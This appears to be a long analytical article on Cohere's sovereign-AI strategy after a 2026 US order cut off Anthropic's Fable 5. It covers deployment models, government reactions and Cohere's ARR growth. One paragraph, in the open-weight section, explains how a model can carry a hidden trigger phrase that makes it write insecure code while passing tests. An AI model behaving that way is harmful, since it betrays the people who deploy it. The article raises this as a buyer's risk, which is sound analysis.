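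These rights give Cohere slower and weaker control than the ability to switch off the model remotely. If Cohere ended the licence, the insurer's copy would keep working, and Cohere might have to go to court to stop the insurer using it. An insurer would almost certainly comply, but a defence ministry in a crisis might not. Either would have days or months to find a replacement, whereas Fable 5 customers lost access within five hours of Lutnick's letter. That is a substantial improvement, though it falls short of the ownership that Cohere's executives talk about.

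The free download of Command A+ fits Cohere's argument better than the paid version does. Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, said at the model's release that organisations should own their "intelligence layer instead of renting it". The download is consistent with this because Cohere cannot withdraw its Apache 2.0 licence. But according to Cohere's documentation, customers who get the same model through a Cohere deployment are subject to commercial agreements and Cohere's usage policy.

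| | Cohere's hosted service | Private deployment bought through a partner | Free download of Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Cohere or a cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Can Cohere switch it off remotely? | Yes | No, if the customer disconnects it | No |
| Can Cohere withdraw permission to use it? | Yes, at any time | Yes, for example when the subscription ends | No |
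| Who helps when something breaks? | Cohere or the cloud company | The partner | The customer's own engineers |

The free download does not include North. A customer who pays for North can connect it to another company's model instead of Cohere's, but Cohere then no longer covers the customer against legal claims arising from that use.

### Why Gomez wants a few champions

Gomez does not think every country can develop its own model. Nolan cites figures from the research firm Epoch AI that put the United States and China's combined share of the world's computing power at 90%. Gomez told AFP that models "require enormous resources" and that democracies should work together to build up several champions, by which he means companies that governments support because they want them to succeed internationally.

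Gomez also had a geopolitical reason. He believed American leadership alone was not enough, and at the G7 lunch he argued that the country with the second most powerful language models should be a democracy, according to French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race*.

Training a frontier model costs so much that it can make sense for countries to pool their money. A country with a tenth of the money needed gets little from spending it alone, but ten such countries could afford a model together. They do not necessarily need their own AI developer, however, because a country can also run a model whose weights someone else has published, as long as it trusts the model and expects newer ones to be published too.

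Gomez's advice also conflicts with his warnings about concentration. He told Nolan that engineers learn not to build a system with a single point of failure, but in the same interview urged governments to "back champions and not spread our bets". In his September essay he attacked large American AI companies for wanting to set safety rules for everyone else. He compared them to the three credit rating agencies that US regulators recognised in 1975, which still had no new rivals 25 years later and then gave top ratings to bad mortgage debt. Governments that choose a few AI champions run a similar risk of protecting companies that stop improving.

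He could reply that the champions he has in mind would receive money and contracts but no power to make rules for their competitors. Private deployment would also limit the damage if one of them failed, because its customers would still have their copies of its models. That answer is reasonable for customers who already have a model, but weaker for the taxpayers who funded the company or for a customer who needs a better model two years later.

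Cohere has worked hard to become one of these champions. Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI in February, and the Aleph Alpha deal followed in April with both governments' support. In May, Cohere formed partnerships with two Spanish companies, the defence contractor Indra and the AI developer Multiverse Computing. It had around 700 staff by June, and Gomez told AFP that Europe was its second-largest source of revenue after North America. Nolan counted Cohere and the French company Mistral among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China.

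That shows that Cohere has political support and few rivals in its position, but not that it can build models as good as the ones customers lost in June. Gomez's hope that a democracy will take second place depends on someone building such models.

Cohere would also profit if governments accepted the argument. Sacra's *Enterprise Contracts Drive Cohere ARR* explains that long contracts for private deployments give Cohere predictable income. Schwarz Digits' statement *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey estimate that demand for sovereign AI could be worth nearly $600 billion a year. Gomez was preparing to raise money when he gave his June interviews. This financial interest is a reason to check his definitions carefully, but not to think him insincere, since Cohere had sold private deployments for years before the order.

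### A German or Japanese buyer

Gomez told AFP that sovereign capability requires infrastructure that a country controls and that "a company and champion within your nation" runs. He complained of "sovereignty washing", by which he meant selling products as sovereign when they do nothing to make a country's supply more diverse or resilient. eNCA does not quote him naming any offenders. In his Fortune article, he gave buyers three things to check:

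- **The model:** Can the customer adapt it and decide when to update it?
- **The data:** Does it stay on infrastructure inside the country, with no outside company able to get into the software or hardware?
- **Autonomy:** Can the customer move the system elsewhere, and keep it running if an outside service shuts down?

A German insurer that runs Cohere's model on its own disconnected computers does well on all three, apart from the legal limits in its licence. It does worse if it puts the same model in a private area of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, because an American company then controls the hardware, even if the data stays in Germany. When Cohere released Command A+, it promised "total data sovereignty" for private clouds as well as for customers' own premises. That promise fails Gomez's own test if the cloud company is foreign. Cohere is more careful in its technical documentation,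 which describes the protection in a private cloud as "somewhat less rigorous" than on the customer's own premises.

Peter DeSantis, a senior vice-president at Amazon, thought Gomez's standard was unrealistic. He said that no nation, not even the United States, has truly sovereign infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Europe’s AI wake-up call*. Amazon sells the cloud services that Gomez warns about, so DeSantis also has a commercial interest, but he is right that hardly any country could produce its own chips, power and data centres. Gomez partly accepts this, since he recommends alliances to countries that cannot manage alone.

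The harder problem for Cohere is that Gomez's argument, read literally, rules out its own model for nearly every country it sells to. He told AFP that without technology built on home soil, a country's data, industry and defence will be "what others allow". A model from Toronto is not built on home soil for Germany or Japan, and in Japan Cohere does not have a headquarters either.

Cohere's first reply is that a local company can run the model. Cohere has no data centres of its own and plans to install its software on infrastructure owned by companies such as Deutsche Telekom in Germany and Mistral in France. In Rome, Gomez also mentioned Stackit, a German cloud provider. The German software company SAP (2026) had already added Cohere's models and North to its European AI cloud. A German operator would meet the definition Gomez gave AFP, which is about who controls and runs the infrastructure.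 In Japan, Fujitsu might be the operator, since Sacra lists it among Cohere's private customers.

The local operator protects customers from a sudden shutdown, but it cannot supply the next model. If Canada banned AI exports, Deutsche Telekom could keep running the version it had, and its customers would notice nothing at first. After a year or two, competitors elsewhere would have much better models. An operator that resold Cohere's products would also bring its customers under the licence described above, unless it negotiated better terms.

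Cohere has a second reply for Germany, which is to share the development. Cohere says its merger with Aleph Alpha gives it headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto. When the companies signed the agreement on 16 September, Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both countries and announced "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". If German engineers help to train the models and the company keeps the weights and the necessary computers in Germany, a Canadian ban would do much less harm. Offices and promises alone would not achieve this, so a German government would need to know whether the Berlin side could train a new model without Toronto.

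European law may also define sovereignty more strictly than Cohere does. According to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, the EU's cloud act defines it by European ownership and control, though this definition is untested. Cohere's promise to remain Canadian, which makes it attractive to Ottawa, could count against it in Europe.

Japan has no comparable share in Cohere, and the company addresses Japanese buyers differently. A sponsored article, クラウド Watch's *デジタル主権時代、データとモデルの持ち方は企業が主体的に定める* (2026), presents a talk by the head of Cohere's Japanese business. It describes sovereign AI as a company's ability to control AI safely on its own data and infrastructure. This definition does not require a national champion. In November Cohere used a similar one, based on an organisation's ownership of its data, infrastructure and operations.

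A Canadian supplier can meet this standard much more easily, and for many customers it is the right one. Pineau told Hemmadi (2026) in April that governments want as much of the technology as possible in domestic hands, while companies want to be sure they will always have access to critical systems. A Japanese manufacturer with a private copy of Command has most of what it needs. The Japanese government has only a second foreign supplier, although that supplier cannot suddenly turn off the copies already in Japan.

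A second supplier is still worth having. If Canada and the United States decide independently, they are unlikely to cut Japan off in the same month. Gomez told his audience in Rome that sovereignty meant diversification rather than decoupling. This more modest argument is easier to defend than his slogan that owning your AI means "owning your future", and it gives Japan as much reason to buy from a third country as from Canada.

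## Other answers to the same risk

Gomez concluded from the shutdown that customers should hold a model themselves, ideally one of Cohere's. Others wanted to keep renting American models, but from several companies and with better guarantees. Still others preferred to download a free model or buy from a company in their own country. All of these options compete with Cohere for the same worried customers.

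### How governments reacted

Carney spoke on Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, during a visit to Ireland. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, quoted him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". He added that "It is never a good idea to have one option." Carney ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, when banks were so entangled that the failure of one threatened the rest. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (2026), he saw a similar danger in "model risk". The comparison holds in that every company relying on the same model loses it at once, but hardly anybody relied on Fable 5 yet, and no chain of failures followed.

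The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was more critical of Washington. At the G7 summit, he told reporters it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He had urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access were switched on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

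His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had already gone further. On 16 June he said that France must not depend on partners "capable of turning off the tap on access" to AI. Lecornu announced €655 million of investment in AI and chose the French company ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir as a supplier of data software to the domestic intelligence service (Molle, 2026, *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*). Palantir replied that its contract, which the service had renewed in December for three years, remained "fully in force". France also planned an AI assistant for about one million civil servants, according to Maddyness.

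Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that rules can change overnight and that "sovereignty means we can still act if things like that happen". He called sovereignty "openness from a position of strength" (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

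Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country's security and defence now depended above all on how capable its AI was. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) includes his remarks and many others. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists both the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those calling for AI sovereignty.

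Most of the large spending plans predated the order. The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, and Carney launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy the next day. The shutdown gave these governments a vivid example to use in defending their plans. But EU leaders did not intend to confront Trump over the order at the G7, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

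### Renting from several American companies

Many businesses saw no reason to leave American suppliers. According to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026), three US companies account for roughly 88% of businesses' use of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other software is built. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Birchall (2026) put these figures to Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty and chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture. Warner said most executives he spoke to still made the same calculation. In his view, the pressing question for them was "how to reduce critical dependencies while alternatives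 mature".

One way to do this is to install a gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and the models it rents. For example, an insurer's claims software sends every claim to the gateway in one standard format. The gateway converts the request to the format Anthropic's computers expect and forwards it. If they return an error, the gateway sends the same claim to OpenAI or Google, and the insurer's staff may not notice. For this to work, the insurer needs contracts with different developers, not just with different clouds that offer the same model.

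Even with the gateway, instructions that produce a good summary from one model may produce a poor one from another, so the insurer has to test its instructions on the reserve model in advance and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. This is a modest job for summaries but a much larger one for an AI agent that carries out forty steps in a row, because a small difference at step three can spoil every later step.

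The shutdown is good evidence for this approach. Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's models remained on sale throughout its 18 days. An insurer with a gateway could have switched its claims work from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and accepted somewhat worse summaries until Fable 5 came back.

A contract can give customers some protection, for example by requiring the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a model, pay a refund, or keep an older version running. But it cannot require Anthropic to break US law, so some advocates of staying with American suppliers want governments to negotiate the guarantees. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that European developers could not compete with American ones at this level. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats in trade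 policy, The Decoder reported. The idea is that Europe could withhold the sites, power and customers that American companies need there.

Michael Geist (2026) made a similar proposal for Canada, which was negotiating with Washington over trade. He wanted legal assurances that Canadian firms would face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion based on nationality. Failing that, he thought Canada should ask for priority over other allies in access to frontier models. Canada already shares intelligence with the United States and helps defend the continent's airspace. Yet Lutnick did not exempt Canada on 12 June, so close ties alone are not enough. A written guarantee would be better, although a president could probably cite national security to ignore it.

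The main weakness of this approach is that all of these suppliers answer to the same government. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and officials gave feedback. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the preview was open only to customers in the United States.

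Suppose each of two suppliers has a technical failure on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both suppliers fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days, so a second contract is excellent protection. But it gives no protection against a single government order that stops both. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the United States now has an "informal" licensing regime for AI without consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. That makes such orders hard to predict.

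So far Washington has restricted only the newest models, and only for weeks. A much broader cut-off is less likely but possible. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, noted that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019, including the ability to open PDF documents, after an executive order by Trump. The council still thought it unlikely that anyone would cut off ordinary office software or cloud hosting on a large scale or for long. A German insurer can reasonably accept that risk, but a defence ministry whose interests may one day clash with Washington's has more reason to worry, because a long cut-off would probably come during such a clash.

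### Running an open-weight model

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote on 14 June that the order was a "massive boost" to open-source models, though he thought the dispute might end the next day. Some investors seem to have agreed with him. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, which publish open models, "surged" that Monday, according to Ground News' *Sovereign AI?*, presumably in share price. The surge reflects what investors expected, not how many companies switched models.

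Open-weight models appeal to worried buyers because nobody can recall a copy. Once an insurer in Munich has the model's files, it can summarize claims on its own computers without contacting the developer. The developer's government can ban further publication, but that does not affect the insurer's copy, which can be stopped only by someone who controls the insurer or its computers.

In mid-2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, were among the best-known suppliers. In Anthropic's June comparison, Kimi K2.7 was one of the less capable models that found the same software flaws as Fable 5. The test was narrow, but a bank's security staff routinely look for flaws in code. A bank could run a free and useful model on its own machines, and Washington had no technical means of turning it off.

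People often worry that a Chinese model will send their data to China, which is a real risk with an app or hosted service run from China but not with a model downloaded to a disconnected computer. Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. A developer can train a model to work normally until a particular phrase appears in a request and then, for example, to write code with a security hole. The bank cannot detect this by reading the model's billions of numbers, and its tests will miss it unless a tester happens to use the right phrase. Disconnecting the computer does not help much if the bank's programmers later install the faulty code elsewhere.

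The same could be true of any model whose training the buyer did not observe, including an American or Canadian one, but a ministry is likely to fear it more from a developer that answers to the Chinese government. The ministry may also worry about political slant in the answers, though this problem is not limited to China. Researchers in Estonia found that open-weight models were the weakest at filtering out Russian disinformation, and they ranked Mistral's best model around 47th of 60, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by The Next Web. A government that wants an assistant for its civil servants should care about this a good deal, though it hardly matters to an insurer that only wants summaries of burst-pipe claims.

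Chinese models also face a diplomatic objection, because the Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. A European bank with a large New York office might avoid a Chinese model so that it doesn't have to explain the choice to US regulators. A country that adopts Chinese models to escape dependence on Washington also still needs somebody in China to publish the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights, The Decoder reported.

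American companies also called for open-weight models in July, though their aim was to make the US AI economy more competitive and accessible. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published the call as an open letter. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the letter began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and had more than 50 by 25 July, when Cohere announced that it had signed. Cohere was the only signatory with headquarters in Canada. Frosst wrote that the people who use the technology should control it, because "otherwise it’s just another piece of tech oligarchy control".

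The signatories also warned against the "misappropriation" of American models, including by distillation. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against this and opposed restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though both sell access to closed models, so the letter is weak evidence that its signatories will publish their best work. Nvidia has an interest in open models because companies that run their own models need chips, and RBC estimates that Nvidia makes 80–90% of the advanced ones.

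Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not sign. Its business depends on closed models, and its safety measures also work poorly with open weights. Anyone who downloaded Fable 5's weights could run the model without the separate systems that block dangerous requests, and would then have something close to Mythos 5. Having the weights would protect a customer from a shutdown, but it would also prevent Anthropic, or any government, from taking a dangerous model back.

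### Buying from a supplier at home

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, had warned for at least a year that American companies controlled Europe's access to AI. At London Tech Week in 2025, he said "you don’t want to leave it to another country" to turn such models on or off. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a French hospital can keep a copy that nobody can recall. The hospital can also have a supplier that speaks its language, answers to French courts and sends engineers when something breaks, which a free download from China does not offer.

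Several European researchers wanted governments to build up more such suppliers. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that Europe must develop and operate its own capable models because the United States can shut off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built up to compete with Boeing. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues for viable alternatives for cyber defenders and for operators of essential services such as energy and transport, since the US government can restrict technology on its own. This case is stronger than one based on ordinary office work, because a society cannot go without power for 18 days while a licence dispute is resolved.

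The difficulty is the quality of Mistral's models, as Mensch admits. "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," he wrote that week, adding that Mistral had steadily narrowed the gap and would release a new open-weight model over the summer. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years and that Europe lacked the data centres and electricity to catch up. Evans placed Mistral's latest models near the bottom of the rankings. Semafor noted that buying only European products would leave the continent behind in military and cybersecurity uses, the same uses for which the German Marshall Fund wanted alternatives. For example, a power company may need a model that nobody can switch off, but that model must also be good enough to find the flaws an attacker will find.

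Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. She argued that if American models are only a few percentage points better, an all-out race may not be worth the cost. Her argument is persuasive for tasks that both kinds of model do well, but less so for work like finding an unknown security flaw, where the weaker model may fail completely.

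Mistral said little about sales in its remarks after 12 June. Its new marketing chief, Brian Hall, thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral's position was so "interesting". In The Next Web's account, neither he nor Mensch said how many new enquiries the company had received. The growth figures that circulated at the time were from before the order. According to NeuronFeed, Mistral's annual recurring revenue had risen from $20 million to over $400 million within a year, but the company disclosed this in February. Evans mentioned its plan to raise €3 billion only two days after the order, so the shutdown is very unlikely to have started the talks.

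Augure, the small Toronto firm that had reported a large increase in emails and enquiries in June, gave no figure either. It sells an AI platform to Canadian professionals with strict duties of confidentiality, such as those in regulated markets, and promises to keep all their data in Montreal. In its launch announcement, Augure said it was betting that these customers would care more about control over their data than about the size of the model. The data centres belong to OVHcloud, a French company, so the product still relies on a foreign supplier. Storing data in Montreal protects the data, but not necessarily access to the model. A lawyer who fears another shutdown would also need to know who trained Augure's model and whether Augure holds a copy of the weights.

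Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that the conversation with customers had changed, "and not only because of this incident". Tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland had already made many Europeans uneasy about American suppliers, so it is hard to say how many of June's enquiries the order prompted.

### Where Cohere's answer differs

An insurer can combine these approaches. It can rent Fable 5 for daily work, set its gateway to switch to OpenAI if Fable 5 is unavailable, and keep an open-weight model on its own computers in case both are down. Cohere might earn nothing from such a customer, because Command A+ is free to download and Kimi is a free rival. Gomez needs customers who will pay Cohere for a private model, North or technical help. Cohere, Mistral and Augure have reported interest, but only signed contracts would show whether the shutdown produced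 many such customers.

How much capability these customers would give up is also in dispute. If Command does the insurer's work nearly as well as Fable 5, private deployment protects against a rare event with little loss of capability. If Command does the work much worse, Röttger's advice to bargain for access to American models is better, and Cohere has to compete with the strongest free Chinese models for the remaining work.

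Cohere's independence matters most to buyers outside Canada. A Canadian ministry can treat Cohere as a home supplier, but a German or Japanese ministry is choosing a foreign company because it is not American. That choice makes sense only if the US government has less power over Cohere than over Anthropic and OpenAI. Otherwise the buyer has added a third supplier that the same government can restrict, and probably a weaker model.

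## Did customers move to Cohere?

As of early December 2026, no buyer appears to have said publicly that it signed a contract with Cohere because of the shutdown. Cohere grew quickly in 2026, but it had grown even faster in late 2025, before the June order, and the figures it has released are not detailed enough to show growth after June separately. The public evidence supports Joelle Pineau's claim that many people got in touch, but not the further claim that they bought something.

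### From an enquiry to revenue

Canada's innovation department bought Cohere's North platform a few months before the order, and the timeline gives an idea of how long such a purchase takes. *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the department hosted a workshop in May 2025 where Cohere demonstrated the platform, and that the department's IT staff then tested it. In August two ministers signed a non-binding agreement with Cohere to explore its products. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* lists a one-year software contract between Cohere and the department, dated 19 March 2026 and worth C$949,200. This is very probably the deal that Hemmadi described in April, which gives up to 1,400 staff access to North.

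The department took ten months from the workshop to the contract, even though it already used a Cohere model to help summarise parliamentary committee meetings. A foreign ministry that first wrote to Cohere on 15 June 2026 and moved at the same pace would sign in April 2027.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) includes a contract as soon as it is signed, while revenue reflects it only gradually, so ARR is the better measure for detecting an early effect of the shutdown.

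Companies can move faster than ministries. The American cloud company CoreWeave connected North to its customer service system in 90 days, according to 智东西's *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), though that may not include the time it took to choose the software. Existing customers can also expand quickly. Shared Services Canada, which provides IT to federal departments, gave Cohere a C$339,000 contract in November 2025. A Government of Canada record shows another in March 2026 for C$1,356,000, four times as much.

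Pineau had particularly emphasized governments outside the United States and China, but few of them could have finished a purchase by the end of September. If the shutdown did increase sales by then, the increase probably came from companies, or from customers who already had a contract and bought more.

Even the number of enquiries is hard to interpret, because Cohere gave neither a count nor an earlier figure for comparison. Cohere had also told investors in a February memo, obtained by CNBC, that its "sales pipeline continues to grow". When Pineau told Handelsblatt in June that the pipeline was full, she may have been describing a sudden change or the continuation of that growth.

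Press reports sometimes described enquiries as demand. The German article *Anthropic-Sperre treibt Nachfrage nach KI außerhalb der USA* (2026) described a jump in demand for AI suppliers outside the United States. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, did not name any new customers when he spoke to Nolan eleven days after the order.

### The deals announced after 12 June

The clearest purchase came from TD, one of Canada's largest banks. On 22 September it announced an initial investment of up to C$25 million over three years, according to The Canadian Press' *TD Bank announces $25M collaboration with Cohere to facilitate AI adoption* (2026). Cohere will work with Layer 6, a Toronto AI company that TD bought in 2018, to explore how AI could improve the bank's productivity, decisions and client experience. None of these aims concerns access to American models. If TD spent the whole sum on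 Cohere, it would be about US$6 million a year.

The University of Toronto came closer to Gomez's argument. Its *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI*, apparently from the summer of 2026, presented a multi-year partnership as a way of "taking ownership of its AI future". Cohere's founders talk much as the university did, but they also talked that way before the order. The university had other reasons to choose Cohere, since all three founders studied at the university and the company's headquarters are a short distance away.

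Most of the other announcements concerned ways of selling Cohere's products, and any sales would come later:

- **Carahsoft**, a distributor, agreed on 30 July to offer Cohere's models and North to government agencies in the United States. Carahsoft (2026) listed the existing purchasing contracts that agencies could use, but no agency that had bought anything.
- **OpenText**, a Canadian software company, formed a partnership with Cohere in September. A Cohere vice-president said the two were targeting similar customers, according to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere and OpenText partner on Canadian agentic AI stack for enterprises*.
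- **PwC**, the accounting and consulting firm, announced a global alliance on 5 October. Cohere supplies the models and North, while PwC supplies the consultants. It starts in Canada, and Stan noted that the companies gave no client, contract value or timetable.

The buyers in the Carahsoft deal are US public bodies, which makes it an odd example of customers leaving to escape American control. They had no reason to fear an order against foreigners, although they lost Fable 5 too. They may instead want a model that runs on disconnected computers, which defence and intelligence agencies wanted long before June.

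In one prominent agreement from these months, Cohere was the customer. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, will provide at least 50 megawatts of computing power for Cohere's new models from late 2027, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026). The two companies will also work together on Arabic-language models. The agreement may help Cohere build better products, but it isn't evidence about Cohere's sales.

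Buyers' silence about the shutdown is only weak evidence that few of them moved to Cohere. A bank with US branches has little to gain from announcing that it distrusts the US government, a ministry might keep quiet for diplomatic reasons, and many private contracts never become public. But Cohere was raising money in the autumn and would have benefited from a well-known customer willing to say it had changed its mind because of the June shutdown. In more than five months, Cohere does not seem to have presented one. That makes a large wave of such customers less likely, though there could still be a few dozen small ones.

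### What the growth figures can show

Cohere's ARR grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. The company released this figure on 29 October with its new funding round (Dina, 2026, *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*). Cohere (2026) said it was raising the money to meet "surging global demand" for secure, sovereign AI.

To see whether growth sped up after the order, one needs ARR in dollars at several dates. Cohere gave only the percentage, so the September 2026 figure has to come from the one a year earlier. Gomez said in October 2025 that ARR had reached $150 million. If it stood at about that level at the end of September, the calculation runs as follows:

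1. Growth of 165% means that ARR was 2.65 times as high a year later. $150 million × 2.65 is about $398 million.
2. ARR at the end of 2025 was $240 million. Cohere therefore added about $158 million in the first nine months of 2026, or $53 million a quarter.
3. To get from $240 million to $398 million in three quarters, ARR had to grow by about 18% a quarter.
4. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, ARR had risen from $150 million to $240 million. That is an increase of $90 million, or 60%.

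On these figures, Cohere added much less per quarter in 2026 than it had just before. But the September 2025 base is uncertain, and the calculation multiplies any error in it by 2.65. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, in millions of US dollars.

| ARR at end of September 2025 | ARR a year later | Added in the last quarter of 2025 | Added per quarter in 2026, on average |
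|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 371 | 100 | 44 |
| 150 | 398 | 90 | 53 |
| 160 | 424 | 80 | 61 |
| 170 | 451 | 70 | 70 |

The two rates would be equal only if the base were about $170 million. That is hard to reconcile with Gomez's statement, since ARR was rising and had reached only $150 million some weeks after the end of September. Growth in dollars almost certainly slowed, unless the company changed how it calculates ARR between announcements.

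Cohere's figures do not fit together perfectly. In the February memo, Cohere also told investors that it had grown by more than 50% a quarter throughout 2025, BetaKit reported. But ARR rose from $100 million in May to $150 million in October, which is 50% in about five months. Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates ARR at $62 million at the end of 2024. Reaching $240 million a year later would take growth of about 40% a quarter. Sacra's estimate may be too high, or the memo's growth rate may have referred to something other than ARR. Nobody outside the company can check, since Cohere is private and does not publish audited accounts.

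Late 2025 is also a hard period to match, because sellers of business software often sign many contracts in the last quarter, when customers spend what is left of their annual budgets. Percentage growth naturally slows as a company gets larger, because an extra $50 million is a third of $150 million but an eighth of $400 million.

The more serious limitation is that only about the last 16 weeks of the nine months came after the order, and no ARR figure for the end of March or June 2026 appears to be public. Cohere could therefore have reached $398 million with either strong or weak growth over the summer. If it added $30 million in each of the first two quarters, it would have reached $300 million by the end of June and then added $98 million over the summer, which would be its best quarter ever and strong support for Pineau. If it added $60 million in each of those two quarters, it would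 have added only $38 million over the summer, and the order would seem to have done nothing for sales.

Whether new customers would show up in Cohere's annual growth rate also depends on the size of their contracts. Ten contracts the size of TD's would add about $60 million to ARR, more than Cohere adds in an average quarter. Ten the size of the innovation department's would add less than $7 million, too little to detect from outside. Changing the September 2025 base by $10 million moves the estimate for September 2026 by $26.5 million, the equivalent of nearly 40 of these smaller contracts. Cohere could therefore have signed dozens of worried customers after June, on contracts that small, without a visible change in its annual growth rate.

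These figures suggest that the order had not transformed Cohere's business by September. They don't rule out a modest gain, or a larger one that doesn't come until 2027. Figures for the end of June and December 2026 would be much more useful than another annual percentage.

### Three hundred customers

Cohere also reported that its number of customers had grown 20-fold in a year, to 300. That means it had about 15 a year earlier, which is surprisingly few. Sacra names five large companies with multi-year contracts (Oracle, Fujitsu, Royal Bank of Canada, LG and Notion), and Bell and STC were already customers. Developers can also sign up online and pay for what they use, and there must have been far more than 15 of them.

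The company must therefore be counting something narrower than everyone who pays it. It may include only contracts above a certain size, or only customers for North. Counting only North customers would fit the dates well, because Cohere made North generally available in August 2025 and could easily have had about 15 customers for it at the end of September. The twentyfold rise would then mostly be growth in a new product's first year. This is a guess, because 智东西 just calls the 300 "global customers", and Sacra and Dina don't define the term either.

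Average ARR per customer is another reason for caution. Fifteen customers and $150 million would average $10 million each, but 300 customers and $398 million would average only $1.3 million. The 285 new customers would be paying about $870,000 a year on average if they accounted for all the growth, and less if the older customers also spent more. The calculation is shaky because the ARR presumably includes money from buyers outside the customer count, but it suggests that a typical new customer is more like the innovation department than TD.

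Dina and Sacra name six Cohere customers. Four of them (Bell, Fujitsu, Royal Bank and the German shipbuilder TKMS) had dealings with Cohere before the order. The other two are TD, which stated ordinary business aims, and PwC, which will also sell Cohere's products. The list doesn't suggest that June was a turning point, though Cohere may have chosen to name these customers because they are famous, so they may not be typical.

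### Other reasons for Cohere to grow

Sacra attributes the growth up to September 2026 to new customers and to existing customers who expanded their use after North launched. According to Hemmadi, Cohere usually charges for North per user, at a price that depends on which capabilities the customer wants. A bank that tries the platform with 500 employees and then gives it to 20,000 can therefore multiply what it pays, which raises revenue without any new customers. Such expansion would have raised ARR in 2026 even without the US order. The improved version, North 2, came out on 5 October, too late to affect the September figure.

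Cohere was also expanding in Europe. In April, Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, described this as part of a wider effort by countries such as France, Germany, Japan and South Korea to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Cohere made four acquisitions in 2026, all in Europe, and a buyer can add the acquired company's customer contracts to its own ARR. The September figure should not include Aleph Alpha's contracts, because that deal had still not closed on 5 October. It is unclear whether the smaller acquisitions contributed.

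Governments were also promoting Cohere. In August 2025, the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a memorandum with the company to improve public services with AI and build up a Canadian technology industry. Cohere then received the federal contracts of March 2026 without competition. In May, Cohere and Spain's Indra signed their memorandum during King Felipe VI's visit to Canada, within what Cohere (2026) described as a framework promoted by the Canadian and Spanish governments.

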